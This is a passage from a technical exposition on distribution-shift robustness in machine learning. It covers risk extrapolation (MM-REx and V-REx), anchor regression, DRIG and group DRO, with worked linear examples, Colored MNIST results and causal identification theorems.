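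|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to $R_O$ alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 25.50 |
| ERM, equal-sized environments | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.80 | 16.52 |
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 11.67 |
| Extrapolated to $\gamma=8$ | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Causal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $s=8$, where the typical shift is about 2.8 times as large as in training, the extrapolated predictor has the lowest loss of any linear predictor. But with no shift its loss is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the best fit. It has a lower loss than group DRO only if the second moment of the test shift is more than about 2.6 times the observed one, so a developer who expects test conditions much like the training conditions should not extrapolate this far.

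For any $\gamma$ in this example, the extrapolated predictor is better than the causal one up to $s=2\gamma+2$ and worse beyond. With $\gamma=8$, the crossover is at $s=18$, and the extrapolated predictor's loss reaches 1.82 at $s=100$. Partial extrapolation therefore still helps somewhat beyond the range it was designed for, but only the causal predictor has a bounded loss under arbitrarily strong shifts of $X_2$. Partial extrapolation helps most when the expected shift is moderate. Extrapolating to $\gamma=2$ gives a loss of 0.63 with no shift and 0.75 at $s=2$, while the causal predictor's loss is 1.00 in both cases.

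In this model, $\gamma$ can be a forecast of the average disturbance as well as a bound on the worst one. The loss is linear in $s$, so the average loss over many test environments depends only on the average of their values of $s$. For example, if half of the environments have no shift and half have $s=16$, the predictor for $\gamma=8$ minimizes the average loss.

The example also shows that an extrapolated loss can be the loss under a real distribution even when the extrapolated density is negative in places. Suppose the noises and the shift are normal. Given $X_1$ and $Y$, the density at $X_2=Y$ is $\sqrt2$ times as high in the undisturbed environment as in the shifted one, so weights of −7 and 8 on the two distributions give a negative density there. But the same weights on the two variances of $X_2$ given $Y$, which are 1 and 2, give 9, the variance under a real shift with $s=8$. The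 negative densities don't matter because the squared loss of a linear predictor depends only on second moments.

### Without an undisturbed environment

Data from hospitals and laboratories rarely include an undisturbed environment. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that doesn't need one. It uses *anchors*, observed variables that influence the system without being influenced by it. An anchor can be a number or a label for the environment, such as the experimental batch. The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear regression on the anchors can predict and the remainder. When the anchors are environment labels, the predictable part is the mean error in each environment.

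Let $L$ be the ordinary squared loss on the pooled data and $L_W$ the loss from the remainder alone. Anchor regression minimizes

$$L_W+\gamma(L-L_W)=(1-\gamma)L_W+\gamma L.$$

This has the same form as the worst-case formula, with $L_W$ in place of the undisturbed loss. Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the anchors' influence from the data before fitting, setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares, and setting $\gamma$ very large gives the instrumental-variables estimate, a standard estimate of causal effects in economics.

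Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst loss over shifts whose second moment is at most $\gamma$ times that of the shifts the anchors produced in training. The result requires a linear system, anchors that are independent of the noise, and noise with the same distribution in training and at test. The anchors may act on the inputs, the label or hidden variables, but the guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchors acted in training.

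In one of their examples, a hidden variable $H$ influences both the input and the label, and the anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$X=A+H+N_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+N_Y.$$

Here the hidden variable $H$ and both noises have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1, but least squares gives 5/3 because $X$ is correlated with $H$. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ gives 9/7, which is optimal against shifts of $X$ up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. If the test environment shifts $X$ by 1.8, the mean squared errors are 4.66 for least squares, 5.00 for the causal coefficient and 4.28 for anchor regression. So even someone who knows the true causal effect can predict better with another coefficient. When $H$ shifts, the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every shift strength tested.

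They also interpret $\gamma$ without assuming a causal model. If inputs, label and anchors are jointly normal, the objective equals a quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. $\gamma$ is the same quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so setting $\gamma=3.84$ minimizes the error at the 95% quantile, and $\gamma=8$ corresponds to roughly the 99.5% quantile. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means choosing how rare an environment to prepare for, provided that future anchor values come from the same distribution as those in training.

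Anchor regression detects a difference between environments only if the difference changes the mean error. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the shift has mean zero, so the mean error is zero in both environments. With the environment label as anchor, every $\gamma$ therefore gives the ERM solution, whose loss at $s=8$ is 1.80 instead of 0.90.

### Several environments and changes in variance

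Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use the environment losses themselves, which also reflect changes in variance. Their method, DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), minimizes

$$\min_eR_e+\gamma_D\sum_e\omega_e\Big(R_e-\min_jR_j\Big)=(1-\gamma_D)\min_eR_e+\gamma_D\sum_e\omega_eR_e,$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ are non-negative and sum to one. With two equally weighted environments, their $\gamma_D$ is twice the $\gamma$ used above.

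Their guarantee again requires a linear system with the same coefficients in every environment. It also requires a reference environment whose noise has the smallest second moments in every direction. Under these conditions DRIG minimizes the worst loss over all test noise with second moments up to

$$S_0+\gamma_D\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0),$$

where $S_e$ is the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment $e$, any shift included, and $S_0$ is that of the reference environment. The shifts may affect the label and hidden variables as well as the inputs. With only two environments, anchor regression protects against at most a two-dimensional set of directions, however many variables there are. DRIG can protect against all directions, if the second environment disturbs every variable.

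The reference environment matters because a difference of second moments can be negative. Suppose one hospital has a noisier scanner and another has noisier blood tests. Extrapolating from either hospital towards the other increases one disturbance and eventually gives the other disturbance a negative variance, which no data can have. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues relax the requirement for a reference environment to a group of mildly disturbed environments, with further conditions.

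MM-REx has the same problem with three environments, even when one of them is undisturbed. For example, the second environment might shift one variable and the third another. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, if the second environment has the largest loss, the weights are −1, 3 and −1. The extrapolated loss then describes an environment with three times the second environment's shift and minus one times the third's. No such environment exists, and the objective decreases as the predictor becomes *more* sensitive to the third environment's shift, until the second and third environments' losses are equal. DRIG avoids this because only the reference environment can have a negative weight. The extrapolated loss in MM-REx is therefore an exact worst case with two environments, one of them undisturbed, but not necessarily with more.

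### Finite samples and real data

All these guarantees assume that the environment losses are known exactly. When the losses are estimated from samples, the error in $R_A-R_O$ is multiplied by $\gamma$. For normally distributed data, Kania and Wit bound the resulting error in the worst-case loss by a term that grows in proportion to $\gamma$ and shrinks with the square root of the smaller sample size. Unlimited extrapolation is therefore risky even where the causal predictor would be the right target. In Kania and Wit's simulations, limited extrapolation could be far better than the causal Dantzig, an estimator that minimizes only the difference between the losses. These simulations used 250 or 1,000 observations per training environment and test shifts with 10 to 1,000 times the training variance.

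Kania and Wit repeat this comparison on two real datasets. In the first, they predict the quantity of fish sold at New York's Fulton market from its price, with fair-weather days as the undisturbed environment and stormy days as the shifted one. They train on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays and test on Wednesdays. The second contains yeast gene activity, with 262 undisturbed observations and 1,479 that each had a different gene deleted. Limited extrapolation had the lower error in each of 1,000 resamples of the fish data and in all 25 splits of the yeast data. The competitor was again the causal Dantzig, so the results are evidence against extrapolating without limit but don't show whether extrapolating at all beats ordinary regression on these data.

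Shen and colleagues compare DRIG with ordinary regression on the activity of ten genes in human cells, predicting one gene from the other nine. They train on 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with a different one of the ten genes perturbed. In the test environments, genes outside the ten are perturbed. DRIG's worst test error fell as $\gamma_D$ rose and was fairly stable for $\gamma_D$ above 5. DRIG generally had lower errors than anchor regression, and both did better than group DRO. The comparison with ordinary regression is less fair, because the 50 test environments are those, out of hundreds, on which regression fitted to the undisturbed cells did worst. Each of the ten genes had also been perturbed in training, so the training shifts plausibly covered most directions that mattered.

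Shen and colleagues' second test has no undisturbed environment, so their main guarantee doesn't apply. They predicted the heart rate of intensive-care patients from 31 variables, training on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital outside the training data. DRIG had a lower test error than ordinary regression on the pooled data, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. This result is encouraging, but 67 patients from one hospital are little evidence about hospitals in general.

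### New directions and nonlinear models

A larger $\gamma$ enlarges the protected set only in the directions of the training shifts. Extrapolation can increase the damage from a shift in a new direction, because it moves weight from features that varied in training to features that did not. The earlier example shows this if we add a second effect of the label, $X_3=Y+N_3$, whose noise has variance 1 and which does not shift in training. The best fit to the undisturbed environment gives $X_2$ and $X_3$ a weight of 1/3 each. Extrapolating to $\gamma=8$ changes these weights to 0.05 and 0.47. If the test environment then shifts $X_3$ instead of $X_2$, with second moment 8, the extrapolated predictor has a loss of 2.25, compared with 1.22 for the undisturbed fit.

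A shift in the label's own equation reverses the whole ranking. In the example without $X_3$, suppose that the test environment adds a shift with second moment 8 to $N_Y$ and leaves $X_2$ otherwise undisturbed. The losses are 2.50 for the undisturbed fit, 4.11 for group DRO, 7.30 for the extrapolated predictor and 9.00 for the causal one. $X_2$, an effect of the label, carries information about the disturbed label, and the more cautious predictors use little of it. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* gives the same caveat for its own method, which can protect against shifts in hidden variables and the label only if those shifts appear in the training environments.

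Nonlinearity breaks the derivation at its first step, because the shift no longer adds a fixed multiple of itself to the error. Keep the data of the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, with normal noise and shifts, but use the nonlinear predictor

$$\hat Y=X_1+0.1\,(X_2-X_1)^2.$$

Its training losses are 1.12 and 1.27, so extrapolating to $\gamma=8$ predicts a worst loss of 2.32. Its actual loss under a normal shift with $s=8$ is 4.00. Rare but huge shifts with the same second moment can make the loss arbitrarily large, because it now depends on the fourth power of the shift. For a predictor that caps the influence of $X_2$, extrapolation overestimates the loss of large shifts, because the actual loss levels off as the shift grows while the extrapolated loss keeps rising.

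Researchers have only partly relaxed the assumption of linearity. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a version of anchor regression that can use random forests or neural networks to learn a nonlinear effect of the inputs on the label. The anchors and hidden variables still act linearly in its model, and strong nonlinearity makes the method harder to apply. Kania and Wit note that their method protects against non-additive shifts only to the extent that additive shifts can approximate them. A nonlinear form of DRIG gave promising results in simulations, but Shen and colleagues leave its guarantees to future work.

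## Equal losses and the variance penalty

In nonlinear models an extrapolated loss is rarely an exact worst case, so the developer can't use $\lambda_{\min}$ to determine how large a shift the model can withstand. The choice of $\lambda_{\min}$ doesn't matter if a model has the same loss in every training environment, because any weights that sum to one then give that same loss, however negative some of them are. Strong extrapolation favours such models, and a penalty on the variance of the losses is a simpler way to look for them.

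### From extrapolation to equal losses

MM-REx adds a penalty of $|\lambda_{\min}|$ times each gap between the largest loss and the others. As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to $-\infty$, the objective goes to infinity for any model with unequal losses, so minimizing it gives the model with the lowest loss among those whose losses are exactly equal.

With two environments, we can write the objective as the average loss plus a penalty on the absolute difference:

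$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}=\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}+\Big(\frac12+|\lambda_{\min}|\Big)\,|R_1-R_2|.$$

*Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* recommends for practical use, squares the differences instead. It minimizes

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f)=\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big),\qquad \beta\ge 0.$$

Writing $\bar R$ for the mean of the losses, the variance is

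$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac1m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)^2=\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_i\sum_j(R_i-R_j)^2.$$

With two environments, the penalty is $\frac{\beta}{4}(R_1-R_2)^2$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM if the environments are equal in size, and letting $\beta$ grow without bound leaves only models with equal losses.

Some papers use the average loss instead of the sum, so the same $\beta$ penalizes differences between the environments' losses $m$ times as heavily relative to the losses themselves. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) also allows the environments to have unequal probabilities, so a developer could give a typical hospital more weight than an unusual one.

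Squaring the difference between two losses makes training smoother. The absolute difference has a constant slope until the losses meet, where the slope changes sign, so training tends to overshoot back and forth. The slope of the squared difference shrinks to zero as the gap closes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* suggests that this is why V-REx did better than MM-REx on Colored MNIST. MM-REx also varied more between runs on three versions of the dataset in which some classes, digits or shades were rarer than others.

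### The standard deviation as a worst case

The variance penalty looks like an arbitrary substitute for extrapolation, but a close relative of it follows from a worst case. MM-REx limits each weight separately. Suppose we instead allow every set of weights within a distance $\rho$ of equal weights. Write $\lambda_e=1/m+v_e$, where the deviations $v_e$ sum to zero and $\sum_ev_e^2\le\rho^2$. Because they sum to zero, we can subtract the mean loss from each loss without changing the result:

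$$\sum_e\lambda_eR_e=\bar R+\sum_ev_e(R_e-\bar R)\;\le\;\bar R+\rho\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{Var}}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It holds with equality when the deviations are proportional to $R_e-\bar R$, so the worst case is exactly the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

This worst case can extrapolate only when $\rho$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{m(m-1)}$, which is about 0.105 for ten environments. Up to that limit, all the weights are non-negative, so the worst case is taken only over mixtures that group DRO already covers. Above it, some allowed weights are negative.

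Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, propose this objective because they found no derivation of V-REx from extrapolation. Despite the method's name, its penalty is the standard deviation:

$$R_{\text{RVP}}(f)=\bar R(f)+k\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad k=\rho\sqrt m.$$

In this form, a strength of $k$ gives a negative worst-case weight to every environment whose loss is more than $1/k$ standard deviations below the mean. At $k=2$, for example, the threshold is half a standard deviation below the mean.

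With two environments, Risk Variance Penalization is the same as MM-REx with $k=1+2|\lambda_{\min}|$. Xie and colleagues call the two methods equivalent in general, but they prove only that, for any one model and dataset, some value of $k$ makes the two objectives equal. That value depends on the model, so with three or more environments the methods can rank models differently. For example, a model with losses 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 has the same mean (0.3) and variance as one with losses 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so neither V-REx nor Risk Variance Penalization distinguishes between them at any penalty strength. MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ scores them 1.1 and 0.7, which favors the second. The difference arises because the variance penalizes an unusually easy environment as much as an unusually hard one, whereas MM-REx weights the worst environment differently from all the others.

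The two variance-based methods also respond differently to the scale of the loss. If a developer predicts lengths in centimetres instead of metres, every squared error becomes 10,000 times as large. The standard deviation grows by the same factor as the mean, so the same $k$ has the same effect. The variance grows by the square of that factor, so $\beta$ has to be 10,000 times smaller to have the same effect. A value of $\beta$ chosen for one problem is therefore unreliable for another.

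### Negative weights in a gradient step

No negative weight is visible in the V-REx objective, but one can appear when we differentiate it:

$$\nabla R_{\text{V-REx}}=\sum_e\Big[1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e-\bar R\big)\Big]\nabla R_e.$$

The bracket is the weight of environment $e$ in a training step. It is negative if the environment's loss is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the mean. For two environments with losses 0.1 and 0.2 and $\beta=80$, the weights are

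$$1+80\,(0.10-0.15)=-3,\qquad 1+80\,(0.20-0.15)=5.$$

The weights always sum to $m$. Dividing them by 2 gives −1.5 and 2.5, so the step is an ordinary gradient step on an extrapolated loss. For the two Colored MNIST environments, the extrapolated environment's colour error rate is $2.5\times0.2-1.5\times0.1=0.35$. V-REx then trains as if colour predicted the label less reliably than shape.

The weight of −3 pushes the model towards a higher loss in the easier environment. That loss rises if the gradients of the two losses are unrelated, but if the gradients are identical, the weights add up to 2 and both losses fall. V-REx can therefore still learn whatever helps equally in both environments, such as recognizing the shapes better, while it unlearns what helps mainly in one.

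In V-REx, the amount of extrapolation changes during training. As the losses approach each other, the weights all return to 1 and the steps become ordinary ERM steps. Risk Variance Penalization keeps its weights at the same distance from equality however small the differences between the losses are, and its objective has a kink where the losses are equal.

### Levelling down

An objective that can raise a loss on purpose invites an obvious objection: a model can make its losses equal by doing worse. On Colored MNIST this is exactly what happens. Measured by 0-1 error, V-REx scores the colour and shape rules at

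$$\text{colour: }0.30+0.0025\,\beta,\qquad \text{shape: }0.50,$$

so it prefers the shape rule once $\beta$ is above 80, although that rule is worse in each environment that supplied data.

Philosophers call this *levelling down*. They ask how a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off can be an improvement merely because it makes people more equal. The question also applies to fairness in machine learning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that researchers have proposed equal loss across groups, such as men and women, as a definition of fairness, and that one proposal measures unfairness by the absolute difference of the losses. With two groups, this difference is the MM-REx penalty. A diagnostic model could satisfy the definition by becoming as inaccurate for men as it already is for women, which would not help any patient.

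The paper replies that in fairness equal losses are the goal, while risk extrapolation uses them as a means to do well in other environments. Levelling down benefits whoever encounters the model in the Colored MNIST test environment, because colour is nearly always misleading there. The paper also shows this with trained networks. Of the penalty strengths it compared, $\beta=100$ gave the lowest worst-case training loss, so group DRO would have chosen that network. Stronger penalties made the networks ignore colour. This raised their training losses but made their performance more consistent across environments where colour and label were related differently.

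This reply is convincing only if the difference between the losses comes from a feature that could become misleading. The two clinics described earlier differ only in their share of older patients. One model had losses of 0.22 and 0.24 there, and the other, which was worse for younger patients and no better for older ones, had 0.30 at both. Their V-REx objectives are $0.46+0.0001\beta$ and $0.60$, so the second model has the lower objective once $\beta$ is above 1,400. No real clinic would benefit from using it instead of the first. The developer can't tell from the losses alone which kind of case this is, but could tell by knowing what varies between the clinics or by breaking down the errors by age.

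A useless model can also have equal losses. A network that gives each class a 50% probability for every image has the same loss in all Colored MNIST environments. Only the first term of the objective, the sum of the losses, is lower for the shape rule than for this constant prediction. When $\beta$ is very large, that term contributes little to the gradient while the losses still differ, so training can end up near the constant prediction.

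### Results on Colored MNIST

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compared the methods on the original version of Colored MNIST and added a network trained on greyscale images, which could not use colour.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
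| Network trained without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The three invariance methods lose about 16 points of training accuracy and gain more than 40 points of test accuracy. They come within 7 points of the greyscale network. V-REx is 1.8 points ahead of IRM, but IRM's result has a margin of ±2.5, so the order of the top three means little.

All three methods used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM with access to the test environment. V-REx did as well as IRM even though the settings were not tuned for V-REx, which counts in its favour.

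High test accuracy on this dataset can also be misleading. In a random search over 340 combinations of settings, some networks were more accurate at test than in training on versions of Colored MNIST with uneven classes, digits or shades. The paper attributes this to degenerate rules such as "not colour", which predict the opposite of what the colour indicates. These rules are wrong on most training images and right on most test images, because the test environment reverses the colours. The paper did not count such runs as successes. The results in the table don't have this problem, since every training accuracy is higher than the corresponding test accuracy.

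### When to apply the penalty

Both V-REx and IRM depend heavily on their settings, partly because the penalty has to be increased at the right time. On Colored MNIST, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* got the best results by training with little penalty for about 100 passes through the data, then raising the penalty in one jump and lowering the learning rate in proportion. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, though still better than guessing. The paper found the two methods similarly sensitive to this timing. Its explanation is that the network first learns features that predict the label, and the penalty then selects the stable ones.

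If the penalty is applied too early, the network has not yet learned the feature that the penalty should select. It learns to read colour within a few passes but needs longer to read shape. While colour is its only useful feature, any use of it makes the losses unequal, so the best way to satisfy a strong penalty is to make a constant prediction. A network that does this also learns slowly, because its output hardly depends on its internal features, so the gradient that would improve them is small.

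Delaying the penalty gives the network time to learn shape features. In the paper's ERM runs, accuracy reached about 85% in training and 15% at test after a few passes over the data, as expected from a network that follows colour. Its accuracy on greyscale images kept rising afterwards, so it was still learning to read shapes while colour determined its predictions. When the penalty is then applied, the network already has a stable feature to use instead of colour.

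If the penalty is introduced too late, the network has already begun to memorize its training images. No rule based on colour and shape classifies more than 85% of them correctly. The ERM and group DRO networks in the table exceed that, so they must have memorized some of the labels.

Memorization disables the penalty because it shrinks the losses. If the losses fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.001 and 0.002, one is still twice the other, but at $\beta=80$ their weights change from −3 and 5 to 0.96 and 1.04, which makes V-REx almost the same as ERM. The gradients of the individual losses are usually tiny by then as well. In the paper's experiments, training a network with plain ERM for long enough brought both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties close to zero, although neither was part of the objective. Once a network has memorized the answers, equal losses are therefore not evidence of invariance. Sagawa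 and colleagues found the same problem with group DRO.

Risk Variance Penalization solves only part of this problem. Its weights depend on the ratio of each loss's difference from the mean to the standard deviation, so they stay the same when all the losses shrink by the same factor. But once a network has memorized its training images, its losses no longer reflect how much it relies on colour, and reweighting them can't restore that information.

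A developer without test data needs another way to decide when to increase the penalty. The paper proposes watching the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on held-out images with the same average relation between colour and label. When this gap starts to widen, memorization has begun and the penalty should increase. This rule identified the best time on Colored MNIST. But the researchers developed the rule from those same training runs, and they say it still needs testing on a different task.

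### What a finite penalty leaves behind

Even a well-timed V-REx penalty doesn't remove a spurious feature completely. When both features are readable, the best Colored MNIST predictor adds evidence from shape and colour. Let $b$ be the weight of the colour evidence, measured in log-odds like the 1.10 for shape. At $b=0$, the losses in the two environments are equal. For small $b$, they differ by an amount proportional to $b$, so the variance is proportional to $b^2$. The benefit of colour in the training environments is proportional to $b$, so it exceeds the penalty when $b$ is small enough.

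We can calculate the remainder by expanding the cross-entropy around $b=0$:

$$b\;\approx\;\frac{0.525}{0.375+0.0028\,\beta}.$$

This gives about 0.16 at $\beta=1{,}000$ and 0.02 at $\beta=10{,}000$. Both values are too small to outweigh the shape, so the predictor classifies exactly as the shape rule does, though its confidence depends slightly too much on colour. MM-REx removes colour entirely at $\lambda_{\min}=-3$, and Risk Variance Penalization does so at the equivalent $k=7$, because their penalties are proportional to $|b|$ and can outweigh the benefit of using colour however small $b$ is. V-REx does not remove colour entirely, but it trains more smoothly.

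Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, predict the same behaviour from a more general theory. They apply Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetization as it warms. The theory expands the magnet's energy in powers of its magnetization, and the terms with the lowest powers determine whether the magnetization disappears at some temperature or only weakens. In their application, the training objective replaces the energy, the model's use of a feature replaces the magnetization, and the strength of the penalty replaces the temperature.

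In their basic model, the prediction is $w\theta x$ for a single feature $x$. The parameters $w$ and $\theta$ stand for two layers of a network, and their product $b=w\theta$ is the model's use of the feature. Training minimizes the average squared loss, a variance penalty of strength $\beta/m$ and a weight decay of strength $\mu$, which keeps both parameters small. Let $c_e$ be the average of $xy$ in environment $e$, which measures how well the feature predicts the label there, and let $\bar c$ and $V_c$ be the mean and variance of these values. If the average of $x^2$ is the same number $q$ everywhere, and all environments have the same loss when the model ignores the feature, their result gives

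$$b=\frac{\bar c-\mu}{q+2(\beta/m)V_c}\qquad\text{for }\bar c>\mu.$$

The penalty appears only in the denominator, so it shrinks the model's use of a spurious feature, for which $V_c$ is positive, but never brings it to zero. It has no effect on a stable feature, for which $V_c=0$. The penalty, $V_cw^2\theta^2$, is fourth order in the two parameters and is negligible near zero. A second-order penalty, such as one on differences between the environments' average features, can eliminate the model's use of a spurious feature at a finite strength.

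V-REx acquires a second-order term if the environments differ in baseline loss, which is the loss when the model ignores the spurious feature. The term's effect depends on where the feature is most useful. If it is most useful in the environment with the lowest baseline loss, using it widens the gap between the losses. A penalty of the right strength then makes the model ignore the feature, and a stronger one can make the model use it in reverse. If the feature is most useful where the baseline loss is highest, using it narrows the gap, so V-REx encourages the model to rely on it. A developer can check for this risk before training by comparing the loss of a constant prediction across environments.

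Wang and colleagues tested the predictions on artificial data, with the two-parameter form for each feature and with networks of one to three hidden layers. As the theory predicts, V-REx weakened the spurious feature gradually and left some of it in place at finite penalty strengths. Group DRO reduced it at first, but the reduction then levelled off. With 256 examples per environment, the methods began to damage the stable features at weaker penalties than with 8,192. In small samples even a stable feature appears to vary between environments, and a penalty on differences doesn't distinguish chance variation from real variation.

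The theory describes where training ends, given features the model can already detect, and doesn't cover when to apply the penalty. But its formula implies that if the model could detect shape from the start, V-REx would not suppress its use of shape, even when applied from the first step. This suggests that an early penalty does damage on Colored MNIST because the network's features are unfinished. A developer could avoid the damage by starting from a network that already has a rich set of features. V-REx would then only have to select among them, and the developer would no longer need to find the short interval between learning and memorization.

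## What equal losses protect against

Strong extrapolation and a heavy variance penalty both push a model towards equal losses across the training environments. This is worthwhile only if the model then does better in environments that supplied no data. Krueger and colleagues argue that equal losses can protect against changes in how a feature relates to the label, as with colour in Colored MNIST, and against covariate shift, a change in how often each kind of input occurs. They prove two theorems about the first kind of change and support the claim about covariate shift with a small example and experiments.

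### Interventions and mechanisms

Both theorems describe the data with a *structural causal model*, which computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, using a rule called the variable's *mechanism*. The noise terms are independent of each other, and no variable influences itself, even indirectly. An *intervention* on a variable replaces its mechanism. The simplest, written $do(X_j=x)$, sets $X_j$ to the constant $x$ regardless of its causes. If $X_j$ is an effect of the label, it no longer carries information about the label after this intervention.

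The theorems share three assumptions:

1. The inputs include all direct causes of the label.
2. The environments differ only by interventions on the inputs, so the label's mechanism is the same everywhere.
3. The noise is equal: someone who knew the label's mechanism would have the same expected loss at every input.

A model satisfies the risk extrapolation principle if its loss is exactly the same in all the given environments and no other model that meets this condition has a lower loss.

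Colored MNIST meets the three assumptions if we treat shape and colour as the inputs. Shape is the only cause of the label, a quarter of the labels are wrong whatever the shape, and the environments differ only in how colour is assigned.

### Three interventions on each input

The first theorem applies to linear models with normally distributed noise and squared loss. Suppose that, for every input $X_j$, the environments include three interventions $do(X_j=x)$ with different values of $x$. Then the only linear predictor that satisfies the principle is the causal one, which gives each direct cause its coefficient in the label's mechanism and every other input a coefficient of zero.

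To prove this, let the label's mechanism be $Y=\sum_i c_iX_i+\varepsilon$ and let the predictor be $\sum_i b_iX_i$. With $\alpha_i=c_i-b_i$, the prediction error is

$$Y-\sum_i b_iX_i=\sum_i\alpha_iX_i+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose that the predictor is not causal, so some $\alpha_i$ are nonzero. Among the inputs with a nonzero $\alpha_i$, choose one, $X_j$, that influences none of the others. There must be one, because the causal model has no cycles. Now set $X_j$ to $x$, and collect the rest of the error in $Z=\sum_{i\ne j}\alpha_iX_i+\varepsilon$. The intervention affects only $X_j$ and the variables it influences, none of which appear in $Z$ with a nonzero coefficient. The distribution of $Z$ is therefore the same for every $x$, and the loss is

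$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_jx+Z)^2\big]=\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\mathbb{E}[Z]\,x+\mathbb{E}[Z^2].$$

This is quadratic in $x$, so it takes any given value at most twice, and three different settings of $X_j$ can't all give the same loss. A predictor that isn't causal therefore can't have equal losses. The causal predictor does, because its error is $\varepsilon$ in every environment.

The earlier example with one cause and one effect of the label shows why two settings may not be enough. There $Y=X_1+N_Y$ and $X_2=Y+N_2$, all noises have variance 1, and the predictor is $aX_1+bX_2$. Under $do(X_2=x)$ its loss is

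$$(1-a)^2+1+b^2x^2.$$

Setting the effect to $x=-2$ or $x=2$ gives the same loss whatever its weight $b$. Requiring the same loss at $x=0$ forces $b=0$. The loss under $do(X_1=x)$ is then $(1-a)^2x^2+1$, and requiring equal losses across three settings of $X_1$ forces $a=1$.

The theorem adapts a result from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), which requires the whole distribution of the errors to be the same in every environment. Under that stricter requirement, one intervention per input is enough if there is also an undisturbed environment and the intervention doesn't set the input to its usual mean. In the proof above, setting $X_j$ to $x$ changes the mean error by $\alpha_j(x-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is then zero only if $\alpha_j=0$. The squared loss can stay the same even when the mean error changes, because fixing an input also removes its variance, and the two effects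 can cancel.

Losses can also stay equal when the environments differ. In another example from *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the only input is a direct cause of the label, and the second environment multiplies this input by a random factor with a mean square of 1 (for example, 0 half of the time and $\sqrt2$ otherwise). Each linear predictor then has the same squared loss in both environments, although the distribution of its errors differs unless it is the causal predictor.

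The weaker requirement applies to any model that has a loss, including a neural network. The older method fits a regression for every subset of the inputs and tests its errors, so 25 inputs require more than 33 million regressions.

The first theorem's assumptions are far from practical. A problem with 100 inputs would need 300 environments, and in each of them somebody would have to hold one input at the same value for every example. A hospital can't keep every patient's blood pressure at the same value. Gene experiments come closer, but deleting a gene sets it to only one value. With images, somebody could intervene on things like lighting and background, but the inputs are pixels. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the losses exactly and can make them exactly equal.

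### Shifts and finite strength

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves a result under conditions that are easier to meet. The paper studies MM-REx for linear models with squared loss, under the name negative weight distributionally robust optimization. Its environments add random shifts to the inputs, as in the linear models discussed earlier, instead of fixing inputs at constants. The shifts never act directly on the label, but hidden variables may influence both the inputs and the label.

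Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the second moments of the shifts in two environments. The formula for linear models gives the difference between their losses as

$$R_1-R_2=u^\top(S_1-S_2)\,u,$$

where the vector $u$ describes how the prediction error responds to shifts in the inputs. It is zero only for the causal predictor. If the first environment has the larger shifts in every direction, the difference is positive for every other predictor, so equal losses identify the causal coefficients. The strength of the shifts matters here, and two environments can be enough.

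The result also bounds the distance between the MM-REx coefficients and the causal ones at finite extrapolation strength, by a constant divided by $1+m|\lambda_{\min}|$. The example in which only the effect shifts follows the same pattern. MM-REx gives the effect a weight of $1/(3+|\lambda_{\min}|)$, which is 0.10 at $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ and falls to 0.01 only at $-97$. Negative weights can make the objective non-convex, but Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that, with strong enough extrapolation, every point at which gradient descent could settle is close to the causal coefficients.

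### Arbitrary interventions

The second theorem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* doesn't assume linearity, so the model may be any function that assigns a distribution over labels to each input. The loss must be a *strictly proper scoring rule*, such as cross-entropy, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted distribution is the true one. The environments now include every possible intervention on the inputs. The theorem states that the only model that satisfies the principle is the label's mechanism $f_Y$, which predicts, for each input $x$, the distribution that the label would have if somebody set the inputs to $x$.

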